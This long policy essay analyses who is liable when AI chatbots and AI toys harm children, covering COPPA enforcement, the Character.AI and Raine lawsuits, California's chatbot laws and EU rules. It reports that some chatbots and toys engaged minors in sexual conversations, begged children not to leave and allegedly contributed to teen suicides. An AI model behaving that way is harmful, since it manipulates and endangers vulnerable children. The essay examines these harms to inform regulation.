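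Of these arrangements, YouTube's label is the best example of a delegated duty that works reasonably well. Disney knew what it was uploading, the question was specific, a truthful answer switched on protections automatically, and YouTube checked some of the answers. Even so, Disney, a large company with plenty of lawyers, did not review its videos properly until it was threatened with a penalty. The FTC chose not to charge YouTube in the Disney case, but it did not declare that YouTube had done everything right after 2019.

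Even if an AI provider asked deployers to declare which of their products are for children, and checked the answers, it would still have to decide what to do about a deployer that, like Disney, leaves errors for someone else to correct.

### Alexa's recordings of children

Amazon ran the whole service behind Alexa, its voice assistant, so it could not blame a deployer for how children's recordings were handled. It kept the recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion. The FTC alleged in May 2023 that even when a parent did ask, Amazon failed to delete transcripts of what the children had said from all its databases. The recordings were commercially useful because children speak differently from adults and Amazon wanted Alexa to understand them.

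Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. According to the Department of Justice, it may not use recordings to create or improve any data product if parents have asked it to delete them, and it must delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent wants to keep them.

In an AI toy, several companies share the work that Amazon did alone. One may turn the child's speech into text, another may run the model, and the toymaker may store transcripts for parents. A parent who asks the toymaker to delete a conversation therefore depends on it to pass the request along to the others. If the toymaker doesn't, the parent will probably never find out, because she may not know the other companies exist.

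The FTC's orders to delete algorithms may worry an AI provider more than its fines. Deleting an algorithm built on pupils' data was probably no great loss to Edmodo, which had already left the US market. But if a provider had trained a general model on conversations unlawfully collected from children, a similar order could force it to withdraw the model and train another. The FTC has not ordered the withdrawal of a general model in any of these cases.

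### When a contract term protects the company that relies on it

Under COPPA, a contract gives the operator of a children's service almost no protection. Edmodo could not make teachers responsible for compliance, and Apitor remained responsible for JPush. An operator can use a contract to get help with its duty, as when a school properly authorises an educational app, but it must give the other party the information needed to help.

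An outside company has more leeway because it can usually rely on a customer's specific assurance, though not on a clause in its standard terms. The InMobi and OpenX cases suggest that even a specific assurance offers little protection once the company's own staff or forms have contradicted it.

Suppose a toymaker builds a bear on the Gemini API, whose terms ban services for minors, and COPPA covers Google in this role. Google would have a strong defence if the toymaker had said it was making office software, and a weaker one if the toymaker had only accepted the standard terms, although the FTC would still need to show that Google knew the product was for children. If a parent then sent Google a photograph of the box, Google would find it hard to defend continuing to serve the account. PIRG's report of toys advertised as using Gemini may not give Google actual knowledge of each one, but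 Google would find it hard to justify never looking into them.

### What changed in the 2025 rule

The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of it. Parents can now let a service collect their child's data but refuse to let it share the data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service. A talking bear can't answer without sending the child's words to a model, so that sharing seems integral. But the FTC stated when it issued the rule that sharing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral, so a toymaker needs a parent's separate consent before sharing conversations for that purpose.

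The revised rule also adds voiceprints, patterns that software can use to recognise a speaker, to the list of personal information. A toy may collect a child's voice without prior consent only if the company uses the audio solely to respond to the child's request, does not disclose it or collect other personal information with it, and deletes it immediately afterwards. A toy that responds to "dance" and "stop" could qualify, but a bear that stores the child's name and saves transcripts for her parents almost certainly could not.

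Before sharing children's data with a service provider or another company, an operator must now take reasonable steps to check that the recipient can keep it secure, and get written assurances that it will. The rule also requires a written retention policy and forbids companies to keep the data indefinitely. Every toymaker now needs a commitment like Curio's 90-day limit on transcripts, although 90 days may not suit all of them.

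These changes make it harder for a toymaker to claim that it never considered its suppliers' practices. They may not change much in practice if both sides treat the assurance as another standard form. Apitor could probably have obtained a signed assurance from JPush's developer without learning where the children's location data went. The assurances also cover only security and confidentiality, so an AI provider can fully honour them while its model gives a six-year-old bad advice. The FTC also kept the actual-knowledge test for outside companies.

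### Safe harbor programs

COPPA lets private organisations certify that companies comply with it. The FTC approves each organisation's guidelines, and companies that follow them gain protection from FTC enforcement. In principle this suits a regulator with few staff, because these organisations do the routine checking and the companies pay for it.

Egelman argues that certification has worked badly. The FTC evaluates the guidelines each program submits, but nobody has a standard procedure for checking whether certified services follow them. Companies with good practices have little reason to join because they don't expect trouble, while companies with poor practices gain protection by joining. The poor results of certified apps in the 2018 audit fit this account, though the sample was small.

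In August 2021 the FTC removed a program from its approved list for the first time. FTC staff had warned the program's operator, Aristotle International, earlier that year that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough, and Aristotle withdrew. One removal in two decades is little evidence of supervision, whether the other programs were good or the FTC rarely looked. Under the 2025 rule, programs must publish lists of the services they have certified, so outsiders can at least test those services and complain about them by name.

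Egelman would keep certification but make it worth having. Parents would gain the right to sue companies that break privacy law, and a company could avoid these suits by passing an audit against open technical standards. A certifier that approved bad apps could lose its power to shield companies from suits, so careful companies would avoid lax certifiers. The obvious risk is that small studios would face many lawsuits over minor errors. The plan also depends on standards that auditors can apply consistently. Experts could write one for whether an app sends a child's location, but they would find it much harder to write one for whether a talking bear's answer about Grandma's tablets was good enough.

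### Two cases a year

Egelman calculates that COPPA has led to an average of two enforcement actions a year in the two decades since it took effect. The 2023 tests alone covered children's apps from 3,390 developers. If the FTC had picked two of these developers at random each year, each developer's annual chance of being picked would have been about one in 1,700. The real chance for a small Android studio was lower, because the FTC also brings cases involving websites, devices and large platforms.

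At those odds, a $500,000 penalty has an expected cost of about $295 a year, and a studio could easily earn more than that from behavioural adverts. Few developers do this calculation, but many reach the same conclusion informally. Egelman argues that developers see removal from an app store as a credible threat, but not action by regulators.

Small companies also often can't pay their penalties. The table compares the penalty in each of these seven cases with what the company had to pay under its settlement. The full figure for OpenX comes from the law firm Hunton.

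| Company | Year | Full penalty | Amount payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| InMobi | 2016 | $4 million | $950,000 |
| Google and YouTube | 2019 | $170 million | $170 million |
| OpenX | 2021 | $7.5 million | $2 million |
| Edmodo | 2023 | $6 million | Nothing |
| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | $25 million | $25 million |
| Apitor | 2025 | $500,000 | Nothing, unless it lied about its finances |
| Disney | 2025 | $10 million | $10 million |

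InMobi, OpenX, Edmodo and Apitor faced penalties totaling $18 million and had to pay $2.95 million, or about 16%. They are closer in size to a typical AI toy maker than Disney is. An order can still hurt a small company through its other terms, such as requirements to delete data or accept audits, but it won't deter competitors that haven't heard of the case.

Stores can act much faster than the FTC. Giella reports that Amazon removed AI toys by at least eight brands within about ten days of the coalition's letter of 23 November 2026. At two cases a year, the FTC would need four years to charge as many companies. The comparison is a little unfair, because a store doesn't need evidence that would hold up in court and can drop a product it decides is more trouble than it's worth. A toymaker whose product Amazon removes by mistake also has fewer ways to defend itself than one charged by the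 FTC.

Egelman proposes directing the FTC's effort at the few companies that distribute apps or receive their data. The number of children's apps affected in each case supports this: thousands for InMobi, hundreds for OpenX, and one for Apitor. For AI products, the equivalent targets would be the model providers, the platforms that resell their models, and the large shops.

### Do a few large penalties deter?

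The best argument for the present system is that large companies watch each other's cases closely. *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (Department of Justice, 2026) reports that TikTok and its affiliates agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million over alleged COPPA violations, with $300 million due immediately. That is more than twice the YouTube settlement. *TikTok will pay $400 million to settle Justice Department lawsuit* (Bell, 2026) reports that the department said TikTok had significantly improved its privacy protections since the department sued in 2024.

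TikTok's progress is weak evidence of deterrence. TikTok was already a defendant, so it had a strong reason to improve before it settled, and the department had a reason to present its lawsuit as a success. Deterrence means that other companies behave better because they have seen what happened to TikTok, and nobody has measured that well.

The YouTube settlement is a stronger example of what one large case can do. It led to a labelling system for every channel, so even creators who had never heard of COPPA had to answer a question about it. The FTC also announced that it would search YouTube for mislabelled videos. But the large fine in 2019 was apparently not enough to deter Disney, one of YouTube's biggest suppliers. Disney knew about the penalty and received corrections from YouTube in 2020, yet it kept labelling by channel.

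Large penalties therefore probably affect the behaviour of the few companies that provide models more than that of the thousands that build on them. A provider facing such penalties might check its deployers more carefully, much as YouTube began to look for mislabelled videos. Or it might respond more cheaply by banning children's products in its terms without checking whether deployers comply.

### Chatbots and toys

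In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots used by children. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. None of the seven was a toymaker, so the orders were better suited to learning about providers' own chatbots than about products other firms build.

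Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wanted the FTC to go further. In a letter of 12 March 2026, published by Gillibrand's office (2026), they asked it to investigate AI toy companies for COPPA violations and for unfair or deceptive marketing. They also suggested that it seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the marketing while a case was under way. Duckworth's office announced the letter in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), which singles out Mattel as a company to investigate, but the letter itself mentions Mattel mainly to ask why OpenAI had agreed to work with it.

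The senators wrote that a search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results. The market is probably smaller than that, since search results include duplicates and loosely related products. If the coalition's count of just over 50 kinds is more accurate, a small FTC team could examine the whole category.

Their argument about deception matters because deception law could cover what a toy says, which COPPA cannot. If a company advertises "a safe, gentle friend" and the toy talks about sex, the FTC can argue that the advertisement was false. It has brought deception claims alongside COPPA claims before, as when it accused OpenX of lying about location data. But a toymaker can avoid the charge by promising nothing. FoloToy, which made no claim of robust guardrails for Kumma, might have been one of the harder companies to accuse.

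State attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA, have used consumer protection law too. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on 14 October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT and related products as safe while speeding up its safety testing. These cases concern OpenAI's statements about its own products, but a state that won could more easily sue over what a provider tells parents or deployers.

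On the same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company holds private conversations with children and adults, many about mental health and relationships. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but a buyer could reverse those limits. The states want any sale of the business or its data to include protections for users.

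Usage policies are poorly designed to handle a deployer's bankruptcy. A provider can close the failed deployer's account, but the children's conversations stay on the deployer's servers and may be among its most valuable remaining assets. A penalty would do little because the company has no money to pay it. Short retention periods would help, since a buyer can't misuse transcripts the deployer has already deleted.

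### Italy's fine against Replika

European regulators can act without proving that a company knew it had a child's data. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. One of the reasons was inadequate age verification, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. Luka had said that Replika was not for minors, but the authority found that the company had no effective way to keep them out.

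Under COPPA, Luka could have argued that it ran a service for adults and had no actual knowledge of any particular child. The Italian authority treated the lack of an age check as a failure in itself. This is tougher on companies that prefer not to ask users their age, and it makes a provider's terms a weaker excuse, because a rule against minors doesn't show that anyone enforced it. European enforcement can be slow, since the fine came more than two years after the authority first ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. But a deployer that sells a general chat app in both countries now has a legal reason to find out its users' ages in Italy, while the law in much of the United States still gives it a reason to avoid finding out.

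## Who is liable for what a chatbot says to a minor

A privacy regulator can punish a toymaker for recording a child without consent, but it doesn't rule on what the toy says to her, such as where to find matches. If a reply harms a child, her family has to rely on negligence or product liability law, or on new statutes about chatbots. The American statutes mostly put the duty on the deployer. The provider might also be liable under product liability law, but a prominent lawsuit that raised the question, over the companion app Character.AI, settled before trial.

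### What a contract can shift

A provider can use its contract to shift the cost of a harmful reply onto the deployer. In a warranty, the deployer promises that something is true, for example that it has every parent's consent, and owes the provider damages if it isn't. In an indemnity, the deployer promises to cover the provider's losses if someone else sues over the product. The provider can also cap what it owes the deployer and terminate the account.

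An indemnity protects the provider only up to the amount the deployer can pay. Suppose a family wins $5 million from a provider over a toy's replies, and the toymaker has promised to cover such claims but has only $200,000. The provider still loses $4.8 million. Insurance would reduce that loss if the provider required the toymaker to buy it and the insurer agreed to cover claims over what a chatbot says.

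The family usually can't enforce the contract. Under American law, an outsider can generally enforce a contract only if the companies that signed it meant to give outsiders that right, and OpenAI's services agreement rules this out. Only OpenAI can hold the toymaker to a rule about keeping minors safe, even though the rule exists for the child's benefit, and OpenAI may prefer to keep the toymaker as a customer.

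The contract doesn't remove the child's other rights, though. OpenAI's clause making customers "solely responsible" for judging the model's output helps settle whether OpenAI or the customer bears a loss. The child never agreed to the clause, so it doesn't stop her from suing OpenAI for negligence. Her lawyers could use the usage policy as evidence, because a provider that forbids explicit replies to minors would struggle to argue that nobody foresaw them.

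### When the maker of a part is liable

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue its maker. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker of a component can be liable too. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out two ways this can happen under Florida law. Either the component was defective and caused the harm, or its maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

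Working together on a design doesn't necessarily count as substantial participation. The ruling cites an earlier case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found that the company had not substantially participated, and noted that most components have to work inside a finished product anyway.

If a family sued over a bear like Kumma, OpenAI could argue that a model that discusses sex frankly with adults isn't defective, and that FoloToy made it unsuitable by putting it in a toy. The family could answer that a model whose safety training weakens in long conversations is defective whoever is talking to it. If that argument failed, the family would have to show that OpenAI took a substantial part in building the bear, which would be hard if FoloToy only opened an account and paid by card.

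A provider that helps a toymaker write its system prompt and test the toy would probably make the toy safer, but would also give a family that sues better evidence of substantial participation. As with the "actual knowledge" test in COPPA, a provider can reduce its legal risk by being less involved.

### Google and Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed conversational models at Google. Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. At the time, the app stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children 12 and over.

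His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her son had become addicted to the app and that its characters had drawn him into sexual and romantic conversations. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

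Google's position is the most relevant to providers. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the app's model, and that without Google's specialised computing services the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged much closer involvement, which was enough for the claim to continue. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports Google's reply that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed any component of the app.

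Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to internal research in which Google employees had warned about the dangers of the company's conversational models. The Supreme Court had declined to hold Twitter liable for a service that was open to everyone. Conway distinguished that case because Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

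A provider that sells API access looks more like Twitter in this comparison, because a toymaker gets much the same service as any other customer. The provider could also say that it didn't know about the toy, since a company isn't liable for aiding and abetting just because it should have known. Not knowing is a weaker defense against a negligence claim. Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. A provider that accepts toymakers without asking questions can still foresee that some of them will sell to children.

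### Suing over the design, not the words

Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected product liability claims over the content of games such as video games and Dungeons & Dragons. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from the app's design. Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms.

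A family suing a toymaker on the same theory would focus more on the missing age setting or the lack of a limit on long sessions than on any single reply. Several safeguards that Anthropic only recommends to deployers, such as age verification and content filtering, are design choices that such a lawsuit can challenge. A jury could find a product defective for lacking a safeguard that the provider had left optional.

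The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and users' right to receive it. Conway accepted that they could assert their users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Another judge could disagree, and if a higher court decided that a chatbot's replies were fully protected speech, it would be harder to win these suits and to defend statutes that restrict what a chatbot may say to a minor.

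### What the settlement left undecided

Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. ABC 17 News reports that the agreement also covered Character Technologies' founders, that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

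No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. No court found that Google had actually supplied a component, or decided whether the characters' replies were speech. The settlement terms weren't available, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the money came from Google. That share might have indicated how seriously Google took the component claim.

Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman told Law360 that it was "historic" that Google could be liable as a component maker. That fairly describes the claim Conway allowed, but she had not found Google liable. The case also involved former Google engineers, a $2.7 billion licensing deal and specially supplied computing, so it gives only limited guidance about a toymaker that signs up for an API with a credit card.

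### When the provider is also the deployer

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his months of conversations with ChatGPT (*Raine v. OpenAI*). The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reports that, according to court filings, ChatGPT mentioned suicide more than 1,200 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted anyone. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths or mental breakdowns.

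OpenAI made both the model and the product, so it can't blame a deployer. It also held the conversations and the flags. In a case about a talking toy, the model provider might have the flags while only the toymaker knew the user was a child, and each could say it lacked the information it needed to act.

A ruling against OpenAI in *Raine* could therefore establish that a chatbot is a product, or that ignoring flags for self-harm is negligent, without settling who is responsible when another company builds the chatbot. According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A provider can still argue that the deployer was at fault.

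### California's "operators"

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The law applies to the "operator", the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. If an app is built on another company's model, the operator is most naturally the deployer. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

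In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Under the law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). SB 243's rules for minors had applied only when the operator knew that a user was a minor.

The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is far more specific than any provider's guidelines for deployers. An operator that admits minors must, by default, turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations and limit each minor to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in the child or discouraging the child from taking a break.

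These rules address several failures that testers found in toys, including long conversations and pleas not to leave. The time limit may not be strict enough, since some of Kumma's explicit conversations took less than an hour. The law also makes clear that a chatbot may give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, to reduce the risk that chatbots refuse too often.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company whose app affected 2,000 children could face $10 million for a single negligent violation, far more than most small companies could pay. Families can sue for actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

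Adam's Law requires independent audits, the first by January 2029, but exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption makes sense because small companies would struggle to pay for an audit, but it excludes almost every company like FoloToy. Until 2032, the audits will mostly cover large firms that already have safety teams.

The law also seems to leave a six-month gap, because it repeals SB 243's rules for known minors in January 2027 and most of the new rules don't start until July. During the gap, operators must still have a protocol for conversations about suicide, but the specific duty to prevent sexually explicit content for minors appears to lapse.

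### Deployers still need the provider's help

Adam's Law requires an operator that admits minors to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A change of model can count as a substantial modification if it materially alters how the chatbot performs. A small deployer may not know how a new model differs from the old one, and the law gives it no right to demand that information from the provider. Teachers who used Edmodo similarly lacked information they needed from the company.

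Deployers could respond by asking for contracts that require the provider to share test results and give notice of changes. That would pass some of the duty back to the provider, but a small toymaker has little power to negotiate with OpenAI.

California had considered putting more of the duty on developers. The first version of an earlier bill, AB 1064, would have required them to classify their systems by potential harm to children and meet stricter requirements for high-risk ones, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Legislators narrowed the bill, and Newsom vetoed the final version because he feared it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, as Newsday (2025) reports.

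### Toys with a short memory

California's toy moratorium, SB 867, applies to anyone who makes or sells a toy with a companion chatbot. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) doesn't mention the company that supplies the model. That company could keep supplying a model for a banned toy without obviously breaking the law, though its usage policy would probably require the toymaker to obey it.

The moratorium also depends on SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. A toymaker could argue that a toy that retains as little as Miko 3 isn't covered, or remove a toy's memory to escape the ban. A toy without memory might be somewhat safer, but it could still tell a child to jump from a roof.

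### Other states and Congress

Ambrose (2026) reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and warns that a patchwork of rules could complicate compliance without protecting children. Colorado now requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's House passed a chatbot bill in September over a senior Republican's objection that it was invasive.

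Different rules in each state are a burden on a two-person company. They may matter less than Ambrose fears if small deployers follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, since building one version for California may be cheaper than building one for each state.

The US House passed a package of online safety bills for young people by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package lacks a duty of care (a general obligation to take reasonable steps against harm), which senators consider essential. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals, which also cover chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends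 in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Senators have also introduced bills specifically about chatbots. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) says that John Curtis and Adam Schiff's SAFE KIDS Act would set federal rules for "chatbot providers". That term could mean the company that offers the chatbot to the public, the company that supplies its model, or both. The bill's effect on a toy or a homework app would depend heavily on which of these it covers.

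### Europe's rules for the whole supply chain

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has made it illegal to sell, put into service or use an AI system that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A toy that used a four-year-old's attachment to keep her talking might be banned if the likely harm were serious enough. A toy that gave one explicit answer by accident probably wouldn't be, because it would not be exploiting her age to change her behaviour.

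The EU's new product liability directive is closer to the claim against Google. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once each country has written it into national law, and expressly treats software as a product. If a product is defective, its manufacturer is liable. If a defective component caused the defect, the component's maker is also liable, provided the product's manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. When both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

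Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person, and medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the needs of its intended users, which helps a family whose toy bear gave a child an answer fit for an adult. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the family can usually claim against the importer instead.

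A provider still has a defence if the defect came from the toy's design or the toymaker's instructions. OpenAI could use this defence if FoloToy had written a reckless system prompt, but it would be much weaker if the prompt was sensible and the model stopped following it after forty minutes.

The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Who carries the duty | Who can enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
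|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | The company offering the companion chatbot | Injured people | In force |
| California Adam's Law | The company offering the companion chatbot | Prosecutors, and children who suffer harm | Most duties start in July 2027 |
| California SB 867 | Makers and sellers of the toy | Injured people | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act's ban on exploiting age | Companies that sell, supply or use the system | Regulators | In force |
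| EU product liability directive | Makers of the product and of defective components | Injured people | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

### Making the deployer alone responsible

The deployer chooses the audience, designs the product and earns the money from it, which is why Anthropic considers it best placed to manage the risks. A family can also usually identify the company named on the app more easily than the company behind its model. If the deployer uses an open-weight model, it may be the only company that can still correct or switch off the chatbot, because the provider can't change a copy someone has already downloaded.

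Small firms may find the duty expensive. The California State Assembly's analysis of AB 2023, a bill similar to Adam's Law, records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The Children's Advocacy Institute argued that the bill didn't go far enough. Both could be right, since a company may spend a lot to comply with a rule and still leave children exposed.

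The bigger problem is that a company with few assets has little to lose. Suppose the toymaker with $200,000 could spend $100,000 on a safeguard that would prevent a 10% chance of a $5 million judgment. The safeguard is worthwhile because it would prevent $500,000 in expected harm. But the toymaker can lose only the $200,000 it has, so its own expected loss without the safeguard is $20,000, and it saves money by skipping it.

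### Making the provider alone responsible

A provider can spread the cost of safety work over many products, because much of the work is the same for every toy. As a hypothetical example, if 500 toymakers each spent $50,000 testing the same model, they would spend $25 million in total. If the provider ran the shared tests once for $500,000 and each toymaker spent $5,000 checking its own toy, the total would be $3 million. The provider can also see a fault in one product and correct it in the rest before another child encounters it.

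But a provider that carried all the liability would have good reason to refuse children's products, as Google does on the Gemini API. It might also make its model refuse anything possibly unsuitable for a child, which would hurt adults as well as a fifteen-year-old with an urgent question about contraception. Newsom raised a similar fear about AB 1064. A careless toymaker would also have less reason to write a good system prompt, because the provider would pay for its mistakes.

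Open-weight models are an even harder case. Few companies would release them, even for uses that have nothing to do with children, if they were liable for every product built on them. But if they had no liability, toymakers could avoid a strict provider by downloading an open-weight model instead. The EU directive compromises by exempting free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity, while a company that sells a toy containing it remains liable for the toy.

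### Sharing the duty

Shared liability gives a wealthier company a reason to supervise a poorer one. If a family could recover the full $5 million from either company in the earlier example, the provider would stand to lose the $4.8 million that the toymaker couldn't pay. Its expected loss would be $480,000, so it would gain by insisting on the $100,000 safeguard, or by paying for it.

It also has drawbacks. Each company can blame the other, and the family may have to pay experts to work out whether a bad reply came from the model, the system prompt or the speech recognition. A provider might respond by dropping small customers and keeping firms like Mattel. And if each company thinks the other will handle a risk, it's possible that neither will.

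Sharing the duty still seems the best of the three, if the law divides it by what each company controls. A toymaker should be liable for failing to tell the provider that its users are four years old, or for selling a toy it never tested in a long conversation. A provider should be liable if it knew about the toy, or would have learned of it by asking a simple question, and either supplied a model it hadn't tested for that age or ignored repeated flags. For an open-weight model, more of the duty has to fall on the toymaker and the shops that sell the toy.

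Rules like these would also need to protect a provider that asks questions and helps its customers. They could, for example, treat reasonable testing and a prompt response to reports as evidence of care, so that a provider that helped a toymaker wouldn't be worse off in court than one that ignored how its model was used.

### Has any of this changed what companies do?

The best evidence on whether lawsuits lead companies to protect minors concerns companies that run their own chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls and began work on age prediction in late 2025, after the Raine family sued, and The Next Web describes these steps as a response to the lawsuits. Character Technologies restricted minors' access to some features while families were suing it. But the FTC was also questioning both companies, newspapers were covering the deaths, and California was passing SB 243, so the changes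 can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

There is much less evidence about deployers that use another company's model. OpenAI released its teen safety policies for deployers while facing lawsuits over ChatGPT, but that doesn't show how many deployers installed them. FoloToy improved Kumma after bad publicity and a suspension, without any known lawsuit. Amazon removed AI toys weeks before California's moratorium was due to begin, so the law may have helped, but a coalition of child safety groups had also just asked Amazon to remove them.

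Testers could use Adam's Law to measure the effect properly. They could open accounts for fictional fourteen-year-olds in California and in a state without a similar law, then have the same long conversations with the same apps before and after July 2027. If the apps improved only in California, the law would be the likely cause. If they improved in both states, deployers might have adopted California's rules nationally, or providers might have released better models. Testers could check whether the models had improved by running the old and new ones without the apps.
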